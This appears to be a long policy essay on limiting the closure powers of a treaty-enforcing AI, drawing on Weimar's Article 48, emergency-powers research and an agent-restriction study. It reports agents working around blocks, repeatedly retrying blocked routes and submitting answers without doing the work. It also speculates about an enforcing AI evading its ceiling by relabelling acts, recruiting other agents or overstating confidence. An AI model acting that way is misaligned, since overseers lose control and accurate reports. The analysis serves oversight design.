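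Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost 21.4% more. An agent whose success rate holds up well under restrictions may therefore be spending much more on each task.

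Seven tasks had no solution within the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to a protected location, and the other required a file from a blocked website. The table shows how the runs ended on the 82 tasks that remained possible.

| How the run ended | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
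| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the drop in success came when the agents lost administrator rights, before the other restrictions applied. This suggests that drafters could do more damage by omitting one widely useful power than by omitting several narrow ones.

The median cost of a run roughly tripled on two tasks when the agents were restricted. Success stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The agents hardly ever gave up when blocked. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of these tasks and attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as rebuilding tools from source code or finding substitute data.

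Some agents also kept trying the blocked route. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, and one had 171. About 62% of network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination that the policy had already blocked, though some of these may have been automatic retries by ordinary software. When a refusal looked final, as with an attempt to write to a read-only disk, no repeat attempts followed. An enforcing AI that has reached its ceiling should likewise get a refusal that is clearly final.

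A blocked agent may also produce work that only looks complete. In one statistics task, the agents computed correct answers but left the software where other programs could not find it. In the task that needed the blocked file, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In the one such run described in detail, the agent had neither obtained the data nor done the count, and it may have memorised the answer. People overseeing an AI that enforces rules should therefore check the breakers themselves instead of relying on its report that a site is shut.

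These results apply only loosely here, because the policies limited kinds of action rather than amounts, and because an enforcing AI would know its ceiling in advance. But the habit of looking for workarounds matters for any ceiling. An AI that has used all 26 closures might ask an electricity company to cut off a 27th site, and the counter would not register it. A low ceiling could therefore lead an AI to exercise power in ways that nobody is measuring.

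The losses were predictable. Under the strictest policy, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 whose standard solution still did. Rehearsing the AI's standard procedures should therefore show drafters where most of the losses will be.

### Which blocked uses count as a cost

Not every blocked use is a loss. An organisation that makes its system directories read-only doesn't want agents installing software there, so when an agent fails at such a task the policy is working. *Permission Denied* measures the losses from restrictions, not how much harm they prevent. The Bank's limit also blocked some lending that should have been blocked. Huang and Thomas say that the Bank's cheap credit had helped fuel a boom in railway shares, and that it continued to lend below market rates in early 1847 until its reserve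 ran low. The shortage of notes in April forced it to stop.

To measure the harm done by a low ceiling, the drafters need to know which of the blocked closures were legitimate. If the ceiling prevents ten closures and a review later finds that seven would have stopped banned runs, the harm is the loss of those seven. The other three would have been abuses or mistakes. The harm is also smaller if somebody else can lawfully close the data centre. A state that can send its own police loses less when the AI runs out of closures than a state that has dismantled every other means of enforcement.

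Hamilton's case for unlimited power is weaker here than it was for national defence. He allowed an exception where the dangers are "reducible within certain determinate limits", and the number of data centres sets such a limit on closures. He also held that people should reject a government, or give it a smaller job, if its structure makes it unfit to hold all the powers its job requires. Drafters who would not trust an AI with 120 closures could likewise narrow the treaty so that it bans fewer runs and needs fewer closures.

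The greatest difference between a mechanically enforced ceiling and the historical limits is that a person could break the historical limits and answer for it. The governors of the Bank could have printed notes illegally, and the ministers who told them to go ahead had to face Parliament afterwards. Having to answer for a breach discourages officials from any they could not defend, but still lets them exceed a limit that proves disastrously low. A mechanically enforced ceiling doesn't allow this. If a lock on the printing presses had enforced the £14 million limit, the letter of 1847 would have been useless unless someone could open the lock.

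Mechanical enforcement therefore makes a shortage more harmful. Machiavelli's republic had to break the law or perish, and mechanical enforcement removes the option of breaking the law. It also prevents the AI from setting a dangerous precedent by exceeding the ceiling. If the member states can raise the ceiling, they can still set one, since a state that has seen them raise it once in an emergency will find it easier to ask again. Letting the AI break the limit when it judges that it must would not put it in the official's position, because the AI has no career or liberty to lose if it judges wrongly.

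A ceiling that nobody can lift in time needs a larger margin than one with a workable clause for exceeding it in an emergency. Machiavelli advised writing emergency powers into the law beforehand, but this has also failed, most famously with Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution.

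## Examine what Weimar's Article 48 shows

Unlike the Bank Charter Act, Germany's republican constitution of August 1919 included a breach clause. Article 48 allowed the Reich President, the elected head of state, to take emergency measures without first asking the Reichstag, the national parliament. In February 1933 Hitler's government used it to suspend basic rights, and the suspension lasted until the regime fell in 1945.

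Drafters could draw opposite lessons from Article 48. Perhaps the ordinary limits on German governments were so tight that ministers came to rely on emergency powers routinely, in which case an AI that enforces rules needs a large margin so that it rarely has to exceed its limits. Or perhaps Article 48 was a very high limit with a purpose test that nobody could enforce, in which case the margin should be smaller.

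### A purpose test and a list of seven rights

Paragraph 2 of Article 48 begins with a purpose test. In the English text of *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, from German History in Documents and Images, if "public order and security are seriously disturbed or endangered", the President may take the measures necessary to restore them, with the help of the armed forces if needed.

Article 48's next sentence is closer to a permission ceiling. To restore order, the President may temporarily suspend seven articles, which protect personal liberty, the home, private post and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property. The list limits which rights he may suspend, but nothing limits how extensively he may suspend them. The only limit on duration is the word "temporarily", whereas Rome's dictator had a fixed limit of six months.

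The President had to report every measure to the Reichstag without delay, and a simple majority there could annul it. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each decree and had to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence. But the President appointed and dismissed these ministers, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* notes that he could call new Reichstag elections at will.

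Paragraph 5 left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed. Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, report that the justice ministry wrote a model decree in the summer of 1919. It suspended all seven rights, gave executive power to the defence minister, increased criminal penalties and set up special courts. Without the statute, governments combined parts of this decree as they needed them. Later attempts to pass the statute failed, partly because Paul von Hindenburg, President from 1925, resisted any limit on his emergency power.

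The wording had also loosened during drafting. The planned version provided for the President to intervene with armed force. In July 1919 four parties proposed adding "if necessary", which Raithel and Strenge explain opened the article to other measures, including legislation. Without that addition, it would have been harder to pass a budget under a clause about public disorder.

### The dispute at Jena

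Article 48 lists seven rights, but the text does not make clear whether this list limits everything the President may do in an emergency or only which rights he may suspend. German constitutional lawyers argued about this at their first annual conference, in Jena in April 1924.

Endo (2024), in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung*, reconstructs the argument. The prevailing view read the two sentences of paragraph 2 together, so the President could infringe only the seven listed articles of the constitution. Carl Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi, who gave the main lectures, read the sentences separately. They held that the first gave the President a general power to take whatever measures were necessary, that the second gave him a special power to suspend rights, and that the list limited only the special power. Suspending an article meant removing its protection generally for a time, whereas a measure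 could depart from an article in one case and leave it in force.

Article 111, for example, guaranteed freedom of travel and residence and was not among the seven. On the prevailing view, the President could not order an agitator to stay out of Berlin if the order infringed that article. On Schmitt's view he could, so long as everyone else remained free to travel. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic*, an article on the conference, calls this a "doctrine of derogation", under which the President could depart from the constitution's legal provisions if necessary to save its political substance.

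Schmitt had earlier thought the two sentences contradicted each other. In a 1921 book, he called it senseless to let a President bombard cities with poison gas and then specifically assure him that he could allow officials to ban newspapers. At Jena, he relied on the drafting history. Preuss's January 1919 draft had no list of rights, and a committee of the German states added one later, so Schmitt inferred that nobody had meant the list to restrict the general power. Endo, who has studied the committee's deliberations, doubts this inference.

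Schmitt accepted some limits. The President could not abolish the constitution, and he had to leave the presidency, the cabinet and the Reichstag able to function. After dissolving the Reichstag, he could not delay the election beyond the constitutional 60-day limit. (Endo finds this last assurance hard to believe, since Schmitt later worked on a 1932 plan for a state of emergency.) The President could also take only "measures" suited to the situation at hand, but a limit that depends on the meaning of a word like "measure" can rise without anyone amending it. In 1921 Schmitt had said that measures could never be acts of legislation. By 1924 he accepted decrees meant to last, which brought his theory into line with what governments were already doing.

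Preuss changed his mind too, in the opposite direction. In 1923 he held that even a dictator had no power over the constitution, but that the President could override an obstacle in it in a particular case without violating it. He conceded that the list of seven articles might prove too short, as any list might. He saw no hurry to pass the promised statute, because he expected the government to need its emergency powers with as few restrictions as possible. In May 1925, five months before he died, he urgently demanded the statute. He wrote that the President could neither repeal nor suspend any article outside the list, and that nobody should ever interpret the power broadly, because people would then use a clause meant to protect the constitutional order to undermine it. Endo suggests that Hindenburg's election and the conflict with Bavaria may explain the change.

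Few of the lawyers at Jena supported Schmitt and Jacobi, though most agreed that the Reichstag should pass the missing statute soon. Five years after the limit came into force, they were disputing whether it was a limit at all, and the man who had drafted it could not be relied on for a consistent answer.

An AI's mandate could have the same fault. Suppose it reads: "The AI may take the measures necessary to stop a banned run. For this purpose it may hold up to 26 sites shut." This could mean that the AI may shut 26 sites and do nothing else, or that 26 is only the limit on closures and the AI may also freeze an operator's bank account if necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing whatever is not listed settles the matter only if the mandate states it. A lock that caps closures at 26 doesn't restrict what the AI does with any equipment it controls other than the breakers.

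### From riots to budgets

Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees from 1919 to 1923. Writers often give 136 as the total for Friedrich Ebert, who was President until his death in February 1925. If Morsey's dates are right, Ebert's total is slightly higher, because he signed at least one more decree in February 1924.

The count is a poor measure of severity. Raithel and Strenge list only 14 decrees up to March 1921 that both suspended rights and transferred executive power. Most covered a town, a district or a province, usually in response to unrest on the radical left. Ebert first applied such a decree to the whole country on 26 September 1923, after Bavaria had declared its own state of emergency. He lifted it five months later.

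He also used Article 48 in economic emergencies, which stretched the purpose test. Preuss objected in 1925 that the article existed solely to restore public security and order, unlike the monarchy's power to legislate by decree, which had served to relieve distress more generally. In the calmer years that followed, the article's only use was to repeal earlier decrees.

Economic use of Article 48 resumed in 1930. That July the Reichstag refused to approve decrees on the budget from Heinrich Brüning's minority government. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and on 26 July, with no Reichstag sitting to object, he reissued largely the same measures and added the budget itself. Schmitt had already noted at Jena that while the Reichstag was dissolved, its standing committee could neither withdraw confidence from ministers nor demand the annulment of a decree.

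According to Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953), the Reichstag passed 98 statutes in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the President issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. The ratio rose from roughly one decree per statute in 1931 to twelve in 1932. The subjects of the decrees also changed. According to the index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the official parliamentary record, the decrees of late 1931 dealt with public budgets, debt and surcharges on income tax.

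The Reichstag did not always vote to annul decrees. The Reichstagsprotokolle also record that motions to annul one failed by 292 votes to 254 in late 1930. In September 1932, Communist and Social Democratic deputies moved to annul a decree on the economy, and Hindenburg dissolved that Reichstag too.

### Prussia and the Reichstag fire

On 20 July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a decree signed by Hindenburg to dismiss the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, and put a national commissioner in its place. A second decree placed Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency rule for six days, in case anybody resisted.

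The Prussian ministers went to court instead. Pauer-Studer (2021), in the magazine *JUSTICE*, summarises the State Court in Leipzig's ruling of 25 October. Paragraph 1 of Article 48 allowed the President to coerce a state that failed in its duties to the nation, and the court found that Prussia had not failed in them. But it also found that Prussia had not guaranteed public security and order, which met the condition in paragraph 2. The judges hoped that this divided verdict would let the two sides compromise. The ruling left the dismissed ministers a few powers, which Hindenburg took away by another decree on 6 February 1933.

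Pauer-Studer argues that no legal body could assess whether the President was acting within the constitution, and that this was a major defect. She gives two reasons: the State Court lacked full powers of constitutional review, and Schmitt and other prominent theorists held that the President was himself the constitution's guardian. She slightly overstates the case, because the court did rule on whether order had been in danger. But it ruled three months after the commissioner had taken over, and he stayed in office after the ruling.

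The Reichstag building burned on the evening of 27 February 1933. The next day the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, brought the cabinet a draft decree and said he had modelled it on the previous July's decree for Berlin. Raithel and Strenge show that its first section suspended exactly the seven rights on the list, in the standard wording of the 1919 model. The prevailing view, which Schmitt had attacked as too strict, allowed everything in that section, so most of the lawyers at Jena could have found nothing in it that exceeded the ceiling.

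The purpose test was no more effective. The decree's stated aim was defence against Communist violence that endangered the state, but the authorities soon used it against church groups and opponents of vaccination as well. Officials ignored the requirement that any suspension be temporary. Hitler, Frick and the justice minister all countersigned the decree as the rule required, but they were the people who wanted it.

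The Reichstag could still have voted to annul the emergency decree. On 23 March, however, it passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. Morsey records that the government had shut out all 81 Communist deputies, and that only 94 of the 120 Social Democrats attended because the rest were under arrest or abroad. The decree had supplied the legal basis for mass arrests of Communists and Social Democrats, so it helped remove members of the body that was supposed to supervise it.

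### Were the limits too tight, or the clause too wide?

There is good evidence that tight limits on their ordinary powers pushed German governments to use the emergency clause. The constitution's drafters deliberately left out a general power to legislate by decree, and Preuss said that Article 48 had to replace both that power and the old state-of-siege law. So a government without a majority had no other way to pass a budget. After Brüning took this route, his successors took it more often. Morsey adds that the decrees and enabling acts of the republic's early years had already accustomed Germans to seeing the Reichstag bypassed.

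This is better evidence for Hamilton's claim about precedent than his own examples of Pennsylvania and Sparta, since the drafters of the 1933 fire decree copied wording from 1919. Historians disagree about how much the copying mattered. According to Raithel and Strenge, Karl Dietrich Bracher and other older writers stressed what was new in the decree, while Hans Mommsen stressed that conservative politicians had given Hitler the instruments he used. Raithel and Strenge themselves hold that the decree's aims and use broke sharply with the past, but that its familiar form eased the takeover and made it look legal. The habit of using Article 48 was interrupted for about five years in the later 1920s, when governments did not need it, even though the constitution and the ordinary limits were the same.

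Those quiet years are hard to reconcile with the view that the ordinary limits were too tight, and so are the six enabling acts that the Reichstag passed between 1919 and 1923. One of them, in October 1923, let the cabinet take any financial, economic or social measures it considered necessary and urgent. Germany thus had a lawful way to enlarge the government's powers, and it worked when the parties agreed, but in 1930 they stopped agreeing. Pauer-Studer reports that critics blame the parties, including those in opposition, for never accepting responsibility for making government work. On that view, the problem lay with the people entitled to raise the limit, and a higher limit would have treated only a symptom.

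A generous standing power to legislate by decree would also have done nothing to prevent the worst uses of Article 48. Papen removed the Prussian government for reasons other than a lack of power to pass a budget. By the night of the Reichstag fire, Hitler's cabinet had already restricted the press and public meetings by a decree of 4 February. If the constitution had given chancellors that standing power, both men would have started with more power.

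The view that Article 48 was a high ceiling with an unenforceable purpose test explains 1932 and 1933 much better. To use it, the President needed a minister's signature and needed the Reichstag not to object, but he chose the ministers and could dissolve the Reichstag. The Deutsches Historisches Museum describes the presidency as a deliberate counterweight to parliament, a "substitute emperor". A history of the period by the German parliament, the Bundestag, lists the right to dissolve the Reichstag and the right to issue emergency decrees side by side among the President's powers. The combination of these powers defeated the check in July 1930, when the Reichstag objected to the use of Article 48 and the President dissolved it for doing so. Of all the explanations, this one bears most directly on an AI that enforces rules, because an AI that can black out data centres could black out the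 one its reviewers work from.

Still, the same text did not destroy the republic under Ebert. Pauer-Studer thinks it posed no serious threat to democracy while Ebert was President, and Endo concludes that the republic would have ended sooner without such powers. The obvious evidence is the autumn of 1923, when the currency was collapsing and Bavaria was defying the national government. But Endo does not work through what would have happened without Article 48, and the government had other help that autumn, including the October enabling act. The article had also caused part of the trouble. Its fourth paragraph, which Preuss wanted deleted, let state governments take their own emergency measures when danger was imminent, and Bavaria had used it in 1922 to resist a national law for protecting the republic.

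So Article 48 probably did help in 1923, and a much lower ceiling might have been disastrous then. But with the ceiling that high, the outcome depended on who held the office. Nazi lawyers later claimed that Hitler had merely continued the Weimar practice of governing by decree. Pauer-Studer replies that the earlier governments had used the article to save a democracy and Hitler used it to destroy one. She is right that their purposes differed, but checking a decree against a list of seven rights would not show its purpose.

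It isn't clear that a shorter list of rights would have helped. Ebert's governments repeatedly suspended all seven, so drafters who had studied the record of those suspensions would have kept them all on the list. Replacing "temporarily" with a fixed time limit looks more useful. Under a six-month limit, the suspension that began in September 1923 would have ended a month before the deadline, while the one that began in February 1933 would have expired in August. Hitler's government would no doubt have ignored or changed the date, since by then it could make its own laws, but a breaker that closes again automatically after six months is harder to ignore.

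### What one case can establish

Weimar alone is enough to disprove the claim that an emergency power will stay within bounds as long as it is written into law. It also shows how such a law can fail. For example, competent lawyers may disagree about whether a list in it is a limit, or the people being overseen may be able to dismiss their overseer. Drafters can check their own text for these faults without knowing how common they are.

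The Weimar case cannot show how common such failures are, which would take a comparison of many countries. It also cannot show what Article 48 contributed, because too much else was going wrong. Schneider notes that six million Germans were unemployed at the end of January 1933. *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933* gives official figures for four Reichstag elections between September 1930 and March 1933. Without Article 48, Germany would still have had the depression and the hostile parties, and its President might have ruled by decree anyway, claiming necessity.

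In one respect, the danger is probably greater than the German case suggests. Late in 1932 Papen wanted to break the constitution and govern through a military state of emergency. He failed after Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott reported doubts that the armed forces could enforce it. Emergency rule needed soldiers and police who were able and willing to carry it out, and this restrained even a President with nearly unlimited legal powers. An enforcing AI that controls the breakers directly doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so wording as loose as Article 48's would be more dangerous in its mandate than it was in Germany's constitution.

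## Count the cost of a ceiling that is too high

Suppose the drafters fear the Pareto tail and raise the ceiling from 26 sites to 120, the number of data centres that could host a banned run. The AI will always be allowed to close every site it needs to. But in a typical year it will have good reason to keep four sites shut and permission to shut 116 more, compared with 22 more under the lower ceiling.

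The spare closures do harm only if the AI shuts sites that host no banned run, whether through error, tampering or aims of its own, and nobody stops it in time. The worst case is then 116 wrongful closures instead of 22.

### How the real limit moves to the purpose test

Under a ceiling of 26, an operator can object to a closure because the AI has already reached the ceiling or because the closure does not serve the treaty. The AI can never reach a ceiling of 120, so operators can make only the second objection.

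The AI will usually have more of the facts than the people judging it, because it collects the power readings and network traffic that made the site look suspicious. The operator knows what its machines were doing but has a motive to lie, and the member states may have only these two accounts.

Even a simple system can be hard to judge from outside. Rost describes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a plain statistical model that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. Its developer claimed trade secrecy, and the court could not compel disclosure. The court let judges use the scores in sentencing if they were warned about the program's limitations. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information.

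Whoever judges purpose therefore sets the actual limit, and the figure of 120 makes no difference. If reviewers accept the AI's account whenever they cannot disprove it, the AI decides how many sites to shut. Reviewers decide instead if they demand independent proof, though perhaps only after the site has been shut for weeks.

A lower ceiling forces the AI to choose among suspects. Suppose somebody has leaked a training method, and the AI is 95% confident that banned runs are under way at each of 20 sites and 40% confident about each of 60 others. Assume that these confidence levels are accurate and that the AI shuts the likeliest sites first, continuing until it runs out of suspects or closures. The expected results are:

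| Ceiling | Sites shut | Banned runs stopped | Wrongful closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| 120 | 80 | 43 | 37 |

With the higher ceiling, the AI stops 22 more banned runs but wrongly shuts 32 more sites. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a single completed run could cause a catastrophe. But somebody has to decide whether 40% confidence justifies a closure, and under the higher ceiling that decision is the only restraint on the AI. The AI could also shut more sites by overstating its confidence.

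### Whether emergency powers create emergencies

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the United States Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A power available only in an emergency gives its holder a reason to find one. Chief Justice Roberts repeated the warning in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). He noted that dozens of emergencies declared under a 1977 statute are still in force, the first of them declared over the Iranian hostage crisis.

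The dissertation *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* tests something close to Jackson's claim, which is whether stronger emergency powers lead to more international conflict. It covers 147 constitutions and over 500 amendments in democracies since 1816. A simple correlation would prove little, because countries that expect war may write stronger powers. The dissertation therefore uses the constitution's specificity as an instrumental variable, meaning that it should affect conflict only through the strength of the powers. On this test, emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment conflict. The assumption about specificity is open to doubt, though, since a detailed constitution may restrain a leader in other ways.

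About nine in ten national constitutions now contain emergency provisions. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more conditions that could justify an emergency.

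Unusually, unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more common among democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. This is surprising, because a permissive constitution leaves a government fewer ways to break it. The finding also counts against Hamilton's argument that governments are more likely to break tight restrictions. However, better rule of law was also associated with more unlawful behaviour, perhaps because violations are easier to detect in countries with good courts. If so, the study partly measures detection.

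Another result gives Hamilton some support. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Governments may be tempted to use broad powers, and to skip a step when the procedure is slow. If so, drafters should keep the AI's powers narrow and provide a quick procedure for authorising their use. But these are correlations, and countries that require a second chamber's approval differ from others in many ways.

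In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), Lührmann and Rooney describe their study of whether states of emergency harm democracy, which covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They combined records of declared emergencies with assessments of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. After controlling for economic development, inequality and other factors, they found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), gives a figure of 75%.

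A change of that size, with the same number of countries over the same years, suggests that the estimate is sensitive to details of the analysis. The estimate is also relative, so if a democracy's yearly risk of decline were 2%, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. Causation may also run partly the other way, because democracies already in trouble declare more emergencies. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) itself calls emergencies a potential symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that may speed its decay.

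*The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) helps separate these explanations. It finds that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. If extra power were enough to cause decline, both types should be associated with it. The difference suggests that much depends on the crisis or the leader's motives, although disaster emergencies may also be shorter and narrower.

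None of these studies measures how far a government's powers exceeded what it legitimately needed, so we can't use them to decide how large the margin should be. They also concern leaders who gain personally from holding on to power. An enforcing AI may not have that motive, but a state that could tamper with it or feed it false evidence would.

### Judging the emergency or judging the means

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the American statute with the dozens of continuing emergencies, has two layers like the AI's mandate. The first is a purpose test, which requires the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The second is a ceiling on kind, which then limits him to the powers the Act names, such as to investigate, block, regulate or prohibit imports.

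In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the Act. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% the next day. His government claimed that the Act allowed tariffs of any size for any length of time, and that no court could review the declaration of an emergency.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise any tariffs, so it did not need to decide whether the drugs or the deficits were a real emergency. The majority found no mention of tariffs or duties among the nine verbs that list the President's powers. It said that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that reading it as broadly as the main dissent suggested would make the other eight verbs "wasted ink". It added that when Congress grants power over tariffs elsewhere, it does so clearly and with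 careful constraints. One such law caps the tariff at 15% and its duration at 150 days.

The court therefore enforced the limit on means, but its ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, and judges were divided. Four judges of the appeals court and three justices of the Supreme Court read the same list of verbs as allowing the tariffs, much as German lawyers had disputed the seven rights in Article 48. A 15% cap would have left no such dispute about a 125% tariff. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President's IEEPA Tariffs*, the President announced new tariffs under other laws after the ruling. An AI that loses one power may likewise pursue the same end with another.

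In South Korea, a court did rule on whether there was an emergency. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and requires the President to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. A military decree banned the Assembly's activities, and troops entered its building. But 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, less than three hours after Yoon declared it. He lifted it before dawn. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court found that no emergency of the required kind had existed, and removed him from office.

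So courts can enforce a purpose test, at least against a flagrant abuse. But the judgement took four months, whereas a majority vote ended martial law that night, and anyone could verify it by counting. Soldiers also helped by carrying out their orders slowly.

A test that applies only after a government declares an emergency also misses rule by decree without a declaration. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that together amounted to this. Similarly, if a mandate applies its purpose test only to what the AI labels a "closure", the AI could avoid the test by labelling the same act "maintenance".

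### Power that nobody uses

The harm described so far comes from misuse. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that power can be wrong even if nobody misuses it. As Rost explains, Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one agent dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily, even if it never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. On this view, 116 unused closures do harm in every year when nobody can effectively contest how the AI would use them.

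A ceiling that is too high can also deter lawful research. Operators who know that the AI can shut them down without answering to anyone may abandon work that merely looks suspicious. The AI's log would not show this loss, because there would be no closure or dispute to record.

Pettit's idea supports a low ceiling less directly than it seems. Under a ceiling of 26, each of the 120 operators still knows that it could be one of the 26, so the lower figure doesn't free any single operator from domination. It does limit the AI's power over them as a group, because at least 94 sites will still have electricity and their owners can organise against the AI. To protect individual operators, the drafters need to give them a reliable way to challenge a closure.

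Rost doubts that people could keep such a challenge effective against an AI far more capable than they are. Rost also doubts that such an AI could meet the standard of "public reason", John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because people lack the tools to inspect it, a problem engineers might fix, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even with full access. Rost concludes that incomprehensible reasoning and permanent domination would require new political theory, because better institutions could not solve them.

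People could instead judge the AI by its results, as they judge a central bank by inflation. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but warns that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. For example, if member states counted closures as successes, wrongful closures would improve the AI's record.

Rost also finds that safeguards which normally work independently can fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a much more capable AI, all these checks depend on whether the overseers can evaluate what it did. If three independent checks each miss one wrongful closure in ten, about one in a thousand will get past all three. But if the checks rely on the same misleading evidence, they could all miss the same one in ten. Drafters who justify a high ceiling by pointing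 to several safeguards should find out whether those safeguards share a source of evidence.

These conclusions are about an AI far more capable than humans, and an AI that enforces rules need not be that capable. Rost acknowledges the objection that a test built from democratic theory is bound to reject such a ruler, but replies that the test isn't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on it. Those results show only that institutions run by people can do well on the test. Rost suggests that a more permissive theory might rely on structural constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference, however capable the agent is. A ceiling built into the breakers would be such a constraint, but only for closures above it.

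### Deterrence and oversight

Supporters of a high ceiling can reply that closures the AI never uses may still deter an attack. Suppose a decoy run costs $1 million, an unstoppable run is worth $50 million to a state, and the AI already holds four sites shut. Under a ceiling of 26 closures, the state can use up the remaining 22 with decoys for $22 million and still make a profit. Under a ceiling of 60, it would need 56 decoys and would lose money.

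Any ceiling of 54 or more removes this state's profit, however, so raising the ceiling from 60 to 120 does nothing more to deter the decoy plan. Deterrence also requires that operators who comply are safe. Operators who expect the AI to shut their site even if they comply have no reason to obey the treaty, so an unreliable purpose test also weakens the case for unused power.

Another reply is that institutions can control a power without removing it. Legislators with staff economists can assess a central bank's performance and change its mandate. Peltz found that abuse of emergency provisions was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. These controls may still be incomplete. Rost points out that member states, a parliament and a court all check the European Commission, yet critics argue that citizens cannot effectively contest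 its decisions.

An enforcing AI with a narrow job may be easier to control than a general ruler. Rost suggests confining such an agent to areas where people can assess outcomes and having several AIs check one another. Data-centre closures partly suit this approach, because inspectors could examine a closed site's hardware and records for signs of a banned run. They would find much less evidence if the AI claimed that the run had been about to start. Reviewers also need meters and inspectors that the AI does not control, and authority to reopen a site before its owner goes bankrupt. A high ceiling is much less dangerous if they have these in practice, but merely listing them in the mandate does not make it safer.

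### Powers that combine

Modest powers, each within its own ceiling, can add up to a large one. In the example, human inspectors have to certify that a banned run has ended before the AI can reopen a site. Suppose the drafters also let the AI schedule the inspections, up to ten a week. The AI could then keep a site shut indefinitely by putting it last in the queue every week. It could put a company out of business this way without exceeding its ceilings of 26 closures and ten weekly inspections, because no ceiling in the mandate covers the two powers combined.

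In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for AI agents because an administrator who reviews permissions one by one may find each of them harmless and miss what they allow in combination. The review may also miss "gatekeeping", where an agent cannot do something itself but can approve or enable it for another. The AI in the example cannot certify that a run has ended, but it can decide when an inspector gets the chance to do so.

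Parisel's method draws a graph of all the agents in an organisation. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. The first is that U can write to something that V reads, or that the two can communicate directly. The second is that U's potential influence on V reaches a threshold, which the owner of the security policy chooses. Potential influence is roughly the greatest distance between an action open to U and one open to V. For actions on two different resources, the distance is

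d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, starting from 0 for the whole organisation, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. If the resources belong to different divisions, D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. If they belong to the same division, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25, so influence that crosses divisions always scores higher.

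An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Suppose the enforcing AI publishes a list of suspect sites. An electricity company's agent reads the list when deciding whom to supply, and a bank's agent reads it when deciding whom to lend to. If the influence exceeds the threshold, the AI's effective autonomy includes cutting off electricity and credit to sites it has not officially closed. All three agents may be within their own limits, and these cutoffs won't change the count of closures.

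Parisel offers this as a way to find arrangements that need a closer look. A path in the graph does not prove that one agent can command another, or that anyone has misused the connection. The method treats every direct communication channel as two-way, because even a reply to a request can carry hidden instructions. This will produce false alarms, and a lower threshold will produce more.

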